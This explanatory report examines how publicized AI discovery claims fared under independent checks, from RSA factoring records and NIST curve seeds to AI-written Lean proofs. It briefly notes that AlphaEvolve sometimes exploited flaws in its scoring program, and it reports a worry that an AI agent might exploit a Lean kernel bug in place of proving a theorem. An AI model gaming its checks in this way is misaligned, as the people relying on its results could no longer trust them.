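# What happened to publicized AI scientific discovery claims after independent scrutiny

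## What is being claimed and what counts as an independent check

An AI discovery claim is a public statement that an AI system found, proved or made something previously unknown. Such claims are older than today's systems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the field to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. A later program, BACON, rediscovered well-known scientific laws from numerical data. King says that Adam, a robot he and his colleagues built to study yeast genes, was the first machine to find new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and running the experiments itself.

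Since 2020, companies and research groups have announced many more AI discoveries, including new materials, proofs of open mathematical problems, drug candidates and biological findings. The systems behind them include prediction models and research agents. People typically frame the question for a prediction model and decide what to do with its answer, while a research agent plans and carries out several steps of a project with little human direction.

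*The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI now produces hypotheses faster than experts can verify them. It also notes that in drug and materials research, "discovery" often means a promising candidate that no one has tested yet. A reader who sees the word in a headline therefore cannot tell whether the substance exists or works. Finding out requires an independent check, which is a test of the claim by people or tools that the claimants do not control.

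### Four claims in one announcement

A company might announce that its AI system has discovered a new blue pigment that will make outdoor paint last longer. That announcement would contain four claims: the result is correct (the compound exists and has the stated structure), it is new, the AI produced it, and it matters.

Suppose a university laboratory makes a compound by following a company's recipe and measures the same structure that the company reported. A crystallographer then finds the compound in a 1971 catalogue under another name. The laboratory's work still confirms that the company made a real compound and measured it properly, but the compound was already known.

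Any of the other claims could have failed instead. The powder might have been a mixture of two familiar compounds. The project's records might show that a chemist threw out hundreds of the system's suggestions and rewrote the recipe for the one that worked. The pigment might fade after a winter of rain. A test that exposes one of these faults will usually miss the rest. For example, X-ray measurements could show that the powder was a mixture, but not that the compound was already listed in an old catalogue or that a chemist rewrote the recipe.

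Fields differ in what makes a result correct. Cornelio and colleagues call physics the easiest case because researchers can often check a hypothesis against both established laws and controlled experiments. Biologists have fewer such laws and rely on manual experiments. In medicine, the standard is the randomized trial, which gives a statistical answer about a population.

Checking whether a result is new requires searching earlier literature and databases for it. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a proposal for how AI discovery systems should work, treats novelty, validity and importance as separate judgments and notes that a claim can be new to the model yet established in the literature. This happened with the October 2025 announcement about the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, when the system had found solutions already in print. Rediscovering a known result is not a sign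 of bad faith. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) gives examples from long before computers, including two geometry theorems that Pappus found around the year 300 and Paul Guldin found again in the seventeenth century.

A result can also be partly new, and experts who agree on which parts are new may still disagree on whether the whole result is. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) therefore breaks a research proposal into its individual claims and checks each one. In one test, each of 100 proposals contained a contribution that someone else had already published. The claim-by-claim method classified 91 of them as partially novel, compared with 76 for the strongest existing method.

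Outsiders often find it hardest to establish whether the AI produced the result. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) examined recent results in information theory and found that the label "AI-discovered" covered quite different arrangements. A language model may suggest a proof, take part in a long mathematical conversation, coordinate computations, or serve as one component of a larger search program. They recommend that authors disclose the AI's part separately in posing the problem, finding the solution, verifying it and explaining it. The claimant holds much of the evidence, such as prompts, logs and failed runs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, notes that outsiders can inspect the manuscript and computer-checked files for a result from an unreleased model, but cannot easily repeat the process that led to them.

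The importance of a discovery is a matter of judgment, and that judgment can take decades. A claim of importance can be checked only if it is tied to something specific, such as a named conjecture or a measurable benefit to patients.

### Five verdicts

| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The claim stood as announced after an independent check | An outside test of correctness and, if the claimants called the result new, a novelty search that found nothing earlier |
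| Narrowed | Something real turned up, but its novelty, scope or authorship had to be restated | An earlier publication, a valid but smaller result, or records of a larger human part |
| Withdrawn | The claimants took back the claim or paper, or a journal retracted it | A public notice |
| Refuted | An independent check showed the claim to be false, whether or not anyone took it back | A counterexample, a fatal error, or a measurement that the claim cannot accommodate |
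| Undecided | No independent check has yet settled the claim | None; every claim starts here |

The claim about the invented pigment would count as narrowed. A claim can be both "refuted" and "withdrawn", since claimants often withdraw a result after someone else shows it is wrong.

A failed attempt to repeat a result does not refute it. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the original data and code, and replicability as getting consistent results in a new study that collects its own data. Rerunning the same code on the same data should usually give almost exactly the same numbers, so a mismatch points to a problem in the computation or its documentation. A new experiment can disagree with an old one because of a simple mistake or because some unknown factor varied between the two laboratories.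 Whether the results agree may also be a matter of degree, so one failed replication with no explanation leaves the claim undecided.

In mathematics, a fatal gap in a proof refutes the claim to have proved the theorem, but the theorem may still be true, and someone may later prove it.

Each verdict applies to a claim as originally worded. *From Solvers to Research* recommends assessing a dated claim together with its corrections and review record, because AI results now go through several versions in a few months. A repaired proof counts as a new claim. Judging claims as worded also makes modest ones easier to confirm. For example, finding a compound in a 1971 catalogue would undermine a team's claim to have discovered it, but not a claim that the team could not find it in two databases.

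### Preprints, peer review, corrections and retractions

Many AI results reach the public before any outsider has examined them. Some appear as preprints, which are manuscripts posted online before journal review, and others as press releases or blog posts with no accompanying paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group of mathematicians and other scholars wrote after a conference in the Netherlands, objects to announcing results without a paper. It argues that companies seek publicity on market timelines, before mathematicians can evaluate the work, and that the resulting reports often overstate the role of the tools and undervalue earlier human work.

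In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to specialists, who advise on whether to publish it and what to change. These referees read the argument and the data but seldom repeat an experiment. Acceptance by a journal is therefore evidence that a few competent readers found no disqualifying fault. This gives a claim some support, but less than a successful replication would.

Journals use several kinds of notice when a problem comes to light after publication:

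- A correction repairs an error and leaves the conclusion standing. An "author correction" is one where the authors made the mistake, as opposed to the publisher.
- An expression of concern warns readers about serious doubts that the editors have not resolved.
- A retraction tells readers that they should no longer rely on the paper. The text normally stays online with a mark on it.

Under Springer Nature's policy, *Corrections, Retractions and Matters Arising*, editors correct errors that do not substantially invalidate a paper's conclusion and may retract the paper when something substantially undermines that conclusion. Retraction does not imply fraud, since the Royal Society's *Correcting the literature* lists honest error as sufficient grounds. It also allows retraction for plagiarism or for publishing the same findings twice, so some retracted findings are true. ICMJE's *Corrections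 and Version Control*, guidance from a committee of medical journal editors, lets a journal retract a paper and republish a changed version if an honest error caused a major change in the results, the underlying science still appears valid, and the new version passes review.

A claim that rests on a paper under an expression of concern is undecided, and it may stay that way. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, issued new guidance on these notices in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should publish one when a paper faces substantial and credible doubts but they lack the information to choose between correcting and retracting it. The matter may end with a correction, a retraction or no change to the paper. If it is never resolved, the notice stays.

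A correction can withdraw one word, such as "new", and leave the rest of a paper in good standing. Editors ask whether the paper's conclusion survives, but the public may have cared mainly about that word in the announcement. A corrected paper may well contain a narrowed claim, so a correction should not be read as a softer retraction or as proof that the critics were wrong. The paper on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, was corrected but not retracted. The absence of a notice also proves little, because the ICMJE guidance does not count matters of debate as errors. Critics can raise those matters in letters or, at Springer Nature journals, in Matters Arising, a refereed format in which the original authors may reply.

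### Degrees of independence

The claimant's own staff are usually the first to check a result. They have an advantage over outsiders because they can see the prompts and failed runs. But they work for the organization that benefits if the result holds up, so even an excellent test by them is not an independent check.

Experts whom the claimant invites are only partly independent. A company might show a proof to two well-known mathematicians before the announcement and quote them in it. The mathematicians give their own opinions, but the company chooses them, decides what they see and can leave out an unfavorable opinion. Such a review is independent to the extent that the reviewers are free to publish whatever they find. Journal referees are more independent because an editor chooses them.

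Uninvited experts examine a claim because it touches on their own work, and the company does not control what they conclude. However, they have only what the claimants released, which for a commercial system may exclude the model, the code or part of the data.

A rival has the skill and equipment to test a claim properly and a strong motive to find fault with it. That motive is a reason to check a rival's objections carefully, but it also makes a rival's confirmation unusually persuasive.

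Some checks are mechanical, and anyone can run them. The simplest is a short program that recomputes a number. The best known in mathematics is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean gives the same result whether the claimant or a skeptic runs it, but it checks only what somebody has typed in. The formal statement, meaning the theorem as written in Lean, may differ from the question mathematicians meant to ask. *From Solvers to Research* also warns that a Lean file covering some of a paper's lemmas does not certify the rest of the paper. Lean does not test novelty either. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) considers counting a theorem as new if it is missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library, but this test fails because the library lacks plenty of published mathematics and trivial statements.

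A check's independence depends only partly on its distance from the claimant. *Discovery Foundation Models* calls independence "not binary" and asks authors to state what differed between the original work and the check: the data, the AI model, the institution, the instrument, the protocol or the analysis. Two AI reviewers may run on the same underlying model. A second laboratory may repeat the pigment company's mistake if it uses the company's software to read its X-ray patterns.

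### Which cases qualify

This report covers only cases in which the claim drew wide publicity, the claimants attributed the result to AI, and someone outside their control then checked it and left a public record, such as a paper, a correction notice or a file that others can run.

These conditions leave out a lot, including failures. In a January post, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that people and companies have little incentive to report that their AI tool made no progress on an open problem, and that such reports spread less widely than successes. He praised two researchers, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, for recording both outcomes on problems including those of Erdős, where the success rate at the time was only one or two percent. Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts, which even generous releases may not supply in a usable form. *From Solvers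 to Research* examined a collection of 719 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. OpenAI reported posing about 4,000 problems, then selecting and combining outputs, so dividing 719 by 4,000 does not give a success rate.

Requiring a public record probably pushes the sample the other way, because someone who checks a famous result and finds nothing wrong has less reason to write it up than someone who finds a mistake. The sample also excludes publicized claims that nobody has checked and results that companies keep secret. The share of confirmed cases therefore doesn't measure how often AI systems succeed or how often their makers exaggerate.

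Discoveries in which researchers used AI without disclosing it are also absent. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, explains why there may be many of these: if colleagues give less credit for a theorem that involved AI, and undisclosed help is hard to detect, researchers who disclose it are at a disadvantage. According to the paper, this may affect early-career researchers applying for jobs the most.

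## Results that can be checked by calculation or against later events

Some answers take months of computing to find but less than a second to check, so anyone who has one can verify it without a referee or a laboratory.

Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. The number 6,887 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, takes 19 failed attempts before 71 goes in exactly 97 times. Checking that 71 × 97 equals 6,887 takes one multiplication.

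Multiplying two primes is much faster than recovering them from their product, and the gap grows quickly with the length of the number. Multiplying two 135-digit primes by the school method takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Recovering the primes takes years of processor time, even with methods far better than trying divisors one by one. RSA encryption relies on this gap, since anyone who finds the two primes behind a public key can read messages encrypted with it. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of products of two primes as a public factoring challenge.

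### Two factoring records

On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number and wrote that it divides RSA-260, one of the numbers on that list. Readers could confirm this with a single division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained. A complete factoring also requires both factors to be prime, which a computer can test quickly. By the next day, Gudipati had entered the larger factor in PrimePages, an online collection of primes (*50286...78379 (130-digits)*, 2026).

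The RSA-260 record lasted 16 days, until Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 on September 19. The names are confusing because, as Cook points out in *New RSA number factored*, some give the number of decimal digits and others the number of bits. RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits, while RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits. The record before RSA-260 was RSA-250, which has 829 bits and was factored in 2020.

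*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number RSA-896 and its two factors. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, which has the same last three digits as RSA-896. Multiplying the full factors rules out the many wrong answers that would also pass this partial check.

The AI's part was harder to establish. Scientific American initially reported that Lu seemingly had not used AI, although Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent, had produced conflicting accounts. Lu credited paper and pencil, perhaps as a joke. Six days after the announcement, he published a technical description. According to kjfriedo's summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Devin agents helped write and optimize the code, tune its settings and organize the runs. The work used a known algorithm and about $414,000 worth of computing.

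Weis says only that he factored RSA-896 with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, adds that Claude adapted existing software and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 30 years. Both factorings are confirmed, but the accounts of what the AI did come from the people who announced the results. Neither result breaks RSA-2048, a commonly used key size.

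### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Answers to historical questions can also be easy to check. In 2000 NIST, the US standards agency, published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in much internet encryption. Each curve came with a "seed", a string of 20 bytes from which a fixed procedure derived some of the curve's parameters. Anyone could rerun the procedure and confirm that the seed produced them. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from.

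Some people feared that the NSA had tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. They had some reason to be suspicious, since the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. But the most popular explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

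In October 2026 Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gave a different answer, which was that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who in 2023 had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own program to test this. His *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) lists the clock readings that lead to the published seeds. For example, starting the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997 produces the seed of P-256, one of the NIST curves, as the 1,842nd candidate.

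Coincidence is not a realistic explanation for the match. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. If the generator produced 10,000 candidates for each second, the search would cover about 6 × 10¹¹ of the roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated seed would be among them is about 4 in 10³⁷.

The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason why half are missing. He calculated that this could have given the NSA about a billion options, even if the agency had been able to pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. Skeptics had described a scenario in which the agency searched for a rare weak curve, which assumed about 10²¹ options. Valsorda concludes that the finding rules this scenario out.

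The origin of the seeds is confirmed. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the prize tripled to $36,864 because the solvers donated it to the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group. Valsorda's post credits ten people at Anthropic, while the company's headline credits Claude. Rerunning the generator cannot show how the work was divided between those people and Claude.

### HAWK

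HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. Its designers had submitted it to NIST as a candidate for a standard meant to resist quantum computers. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half and that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack did not affect any production system.

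Anthropic released code to verify the result and posted the finding to NIST's public mailing list. According to the security newsletter Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result checked out. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the original post. The newsletter cautions that this is the time between two public messages and does not show how long anyone spent evaluating the attack. NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn by its submission team.

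HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme, and the claimed attack on it is confirmed. They knew HAWK better than anyone and had the strongest motive to find a mistake in the attack. They could have restored the lost security with larger parameters, but HAWK would have lost much of the speed and compactness that made it attractive.

### AlphaEvolve and the multiplication of matrices

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses easy checks to guide its search. A language model writes programs to solve a problem, a second program scores their output, and the highest-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round.

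The original *AlphaEvolve* paper (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The best arrangement known before had 592. A computer can check the result by confirming that none of the 175,528 pairs of spheres overlap. This proves that 593 spheres fit, but leaves open whether 594 would.

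Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known result in 23 of them, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. The paper therefore reports the number of attempts as well as the successes, but the team chose the problems, so 23 out of 67 is not a success rate for mathematics in general. The team was also only partly independent, because it included Google DeepMind staff as well as university mathematicians.

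Researchers using AlphaEvolve found that it sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring program. For example, if the program tolerates small rounding errors, a search for high scores may find an arrangement that passes only because of those errors. Using exact arithmetic removes this particular flaw.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result can be checked by calculation, but the check does not establish that the result is new. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2×2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. A short program can check it exactly by expanding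 the formulas and comparing 4,096 coefficients with their required values.

Shmuel Winograd had already published a method in 1968 that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman reduced the count to 46 in 1970. Both methods assume that *ab* equals *ba*, which is true for ordinary and complex numbers but generally not for matrices, so unlike Strassen's method, they cannot be applied to blocks of a larger matrix. The saving of one multiplication adds up when a method is used repeatedly on blocks, because the work for large *n*×*n* matrices then grows roughly as *n*^2.79 with 48 multiplications and as *n*^2.81 with 49.

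Another Google DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had found a method in 2022 that needed only 47 multiplications and did not assume that *ab* equals *ba*, but it worked only in a form of arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's advance was to get below 49 with a method that works on blocks and in ordinary arithmetic. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic converted it into a version that needs only rational numbers (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2025). The claim is confirmed with those qualifications, but the simpler version, that AI had found the first way to multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, is too broad.

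### A formula for gluon scattering

A formula that covers infinitely many cases is harder to check, because nobody can calculate every case. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.2 had conjectured such a formula for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The formula appears in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* by Guevara, Lupsasca, Skinner and colleagues (2026).

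Physicists use amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. They had often assumed that, at the simplest level of approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon has negative helicity (a measure of how its spin lines up with its motion) and all the others have positive helicity. The paper identifies an exception for certain alignments of the particles' momenta. Its human authors had worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons, but the expressions were becoming very long. GPT-5.2 simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then produced a proof.

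The authors tested the formula with a recursion relation, a rule that builds the amplitude for a given number of gluons from the results for smaller numbers. A correct formula must give the same answer as this construction. It must also satisfy several identities that follow from the symmetries of the theory. One of them says that if gluon 1 moves through the possible positions among the others, the amplitudes add up to zero. For four gluons,

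A(1,2,3,4) + A(2,1,3,4) + A(2,3,1,4) = 0.

Another condition, the soft theorem, requires that as one gluon's energy approaches zero, the amplitude reduces to the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor. A guess that only fitted the cases already worked out would be unlikely to pass all these tests. The model had not been given the identities as a template for its answer, and they are not obvious from the formula.

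The authors, some of whom worked for OpenAI, ran these tests themselves, so the tests are not an independent check. Other physicists can repeat them using the paper.

Some opinions about the formula's importance came from physicists whom OpenAI quoted in its announcement. Nima Arkani-Hamed said he had been curious about these processes for about 15 years and welcomed the simple expressions. He also said that finding simple formulas like these had long seemed to him a task computers might automate. Nathaniel Craig judged the work to be of journal quality. The formula has limited direct use because no particle collider can produce the special alignments, which require either complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions.

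### Hurricane forecasts

A forecast can be checked by waiting for the outcome. A hurricane model might predict where the center of a storm will be in three days. Three days later, meteorologists measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and they average these errors over many forecasts. The developer cannot adjust a forecast after issuing it, and the outcome cannot have been in the model's training data. A test on past storms lacks this second safeguard unless the developer keeps those storms out of the training data.

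The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the center ranks the model among its best tools. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season through September 6. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

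The claim that the model forecasts storm tracks well is confirmed. The size of its lead is less certain, because part of one season contains few storms and one unusual storm can shift the averages. The center's forecasters can also consult the model before issuing their own forecast, so the comparison is not between AI and people working without it.

### When the answer key is wrong

Many calculations cannot be checked with a quick test such as multiplication or against a later event. Their answers are usually compared with an expert's, which may be wrong.

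In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 49 of the 50, for under $3 each on average. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, but on review found that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors.

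Those errors came to light because the model's answers differed from the answer key. If a model and an expert make the same mistake, the model's answer is marked correct and nobody has a reason to recheck it. Rechecking only the disagreements therefore corrects answers unfairly marked wrong but misses these shared mistakes. A second expert could catch some of them by solving a sample of the problems without seeing either answer.

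## Checking that a mathematical proof is correct

To check a proof of an open problem, someone has to make sure that each step follows from the earlier ones. Either an expert reads the proof, or someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean and a computer checks it. There is no answer key to compare the proof with, and working out examples can't establish the result when it covers infinitely many cases, as it usually does.

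### Reading by experts

Written proofs skip most of their logical steps. An author may write that a bound follows from a standard argument and expect readers to know which one. Experts therefore work out the overall plan, try it on small cases, and slow down wherever the author does something unusual, rather than checking every inference. They may also ask whether the same argument would prove something known to be false. If it would, the proof contains a mistake, even if nobody has located it.

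An expert who checks a proof by reading it comes to understand it, but the work is slow and few people can do it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result.

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians posed First Proof, a set of ten research problems they had already solved, to test whether AI could write correct proofs. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten, posted its attempts on February 14 and initially thought six were likely correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its claim for one of the six, problem 2, because the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had convinced it that the proof was wrong. It still gave the other five a high chance of being correct.

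The claim about problem 2 has therefore been both refuted and withdrawn. OpenAI summarized the expert feedback on the other five problems instead of publishing it, so its post doesn't settle whether those proofs are correct. Five out of ten is also not the model's unaided success rate, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry promising strategies, asked it to expand parts of proofs after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems.

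Three months later, another unreleased OpenAI model answered a question that Erdős had asked in 1946. He wanted to know how many pairs of points can be exactly one inch apart when *n* points are placed on a sheet of paper. A 10 × 10 square grid with one-inch spacing has 180 such pairs. Erdős knew that grids with a carefully chosen spacing do better, because the number of pairs then grows slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the number of pairs stays below *n* raised to any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, once *n* is large enough. The model disproved this, so for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

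The counterexample is confirmed. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that nine mathematicians worked on it and published a companion paper verifying it. One of them, Thomas Bloom, runs the main website on Erdős's problems and had already shown he was willing to contradict OpenAI by publicly correcting its October 2025 announcement about those problems. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, used ChatGPT to write a complete Lean version of the counterexample.

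Experts also examined a proof that a computer had already checked. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a proof about "pure" quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons without quarks. Physicists have calculated with this theory for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. The proof solves half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The other half, called the mass gap, was still open in late November.

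A computer can check a proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists only after someone has defined what counts as such a theory, and a careless definition could make the theorem much easier than the real problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A proof checker could not have detected that omission. The objection concerns credit and does not make the theorem any less new, so the claim that the theory exists is confirmed.

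### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Thomas Hales wanted a formal proof to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, was correct (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). The formal version took about 20 years of human labor and ran to about 500,000 lines.

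Here is a very short example, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that, for any two statements *A* and *B*, if "*A* and *B*" is true, then "*B* and *A*" is true. Here h is a proof of "*A* and *B*". The second line is the proof, which takes the proofs of *A* and *B* out of h and combines them in the opposite order.

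Programming languages sort objects into types, such as whole numbers and pieces of text, and report an error if a program uses one where it needs the other. Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof of it as an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out its type and compares it with the statement. If the second line were ⟨h.left, h.right⟩, it would give a proof of *A* where the statement requires a proof of *B*, so Lean would reject it.

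The formal statement can itself be wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and longtime Lean user, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Someone writing this in Lean with the natural numbers might forget that Lean counts zero among them. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

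A mistake that makes the theorem trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem would be true only because it covers no cases, and Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of it.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such a mistake easily, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. Buzzard mentions a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The Lean statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully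 checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that these definitions are right, because a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false.

The proof file comes after the statement. Its author can use anything in Mathlib, which according to Hales contains nearly 300,000 theorems. Authors usually write commands called tactics, which tell Lean how to find the logical steps and assemble the proof object. They rarely spell out each step the way the example above does. Running Lean on the files to build proof objects is called compiling.

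Compiling a large proof can require a powerful computer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The Lean proof was 13 million lines long and took 11 days to produce. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, he ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer, because code written by an AI could in principle delete his files. His computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

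A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every finished proof object. As long as the kernel works properly, a bug in a tactic or nonsense written by an AI model can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

The kernel cannot check the axioms, which are the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's three standard axioms correspond to ordinary mathematical practice. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to choose an object from any collection that is not empty. The third allows objects grouped together as equivalent, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, to be treated as equal. Anyone can add further axioms to a file, including one that asserts the theorem they want to prove. This is easy to detect if somebody runs the command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

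People who do not know Lean have trouble confirming for themselves that a proof passes Lean's checker, that no one has added an axiom, and that the formal statement means the same as the claim in words. For this reason, Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a public registry for Lean proofs in August.

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found very few serious bugs for years, until AI models became good at looking for them in 2026. Some users then worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being asked.

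The usual safeguard is to export the proof objects to a plain data file and check them with a second kernel that someone else wrote, often in another programming language. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to also be in the other. Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. This proof assumes the usual axioms of set theory, which most mathematicians already rely on.

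### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the inputs at which the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are known zeros. The hypothesis says that every other zero is a complex number with real part 1/2, which would put those zeros on one vertical line. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that new claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

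On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that encode information such as how many primes end in 7.

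Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask before accepting a Lean proof as evidence that a theorem is correct. He was writing about AI-generated proofs in general, with OpenAI's October papers particularly in mind. Lean users then applied his questions to Alpöge's files and reported the answers on November 21 in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

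| Buzzard's question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Yes. It was part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported file. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two separate programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match. |
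| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it. |

Mathlib's statement made it much easier to check what Alpöge had proved. It takes up two lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so nobody had to read thousands of lines of new definitions. The statement is that if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 separately because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, even though zeta is undefined at 1.

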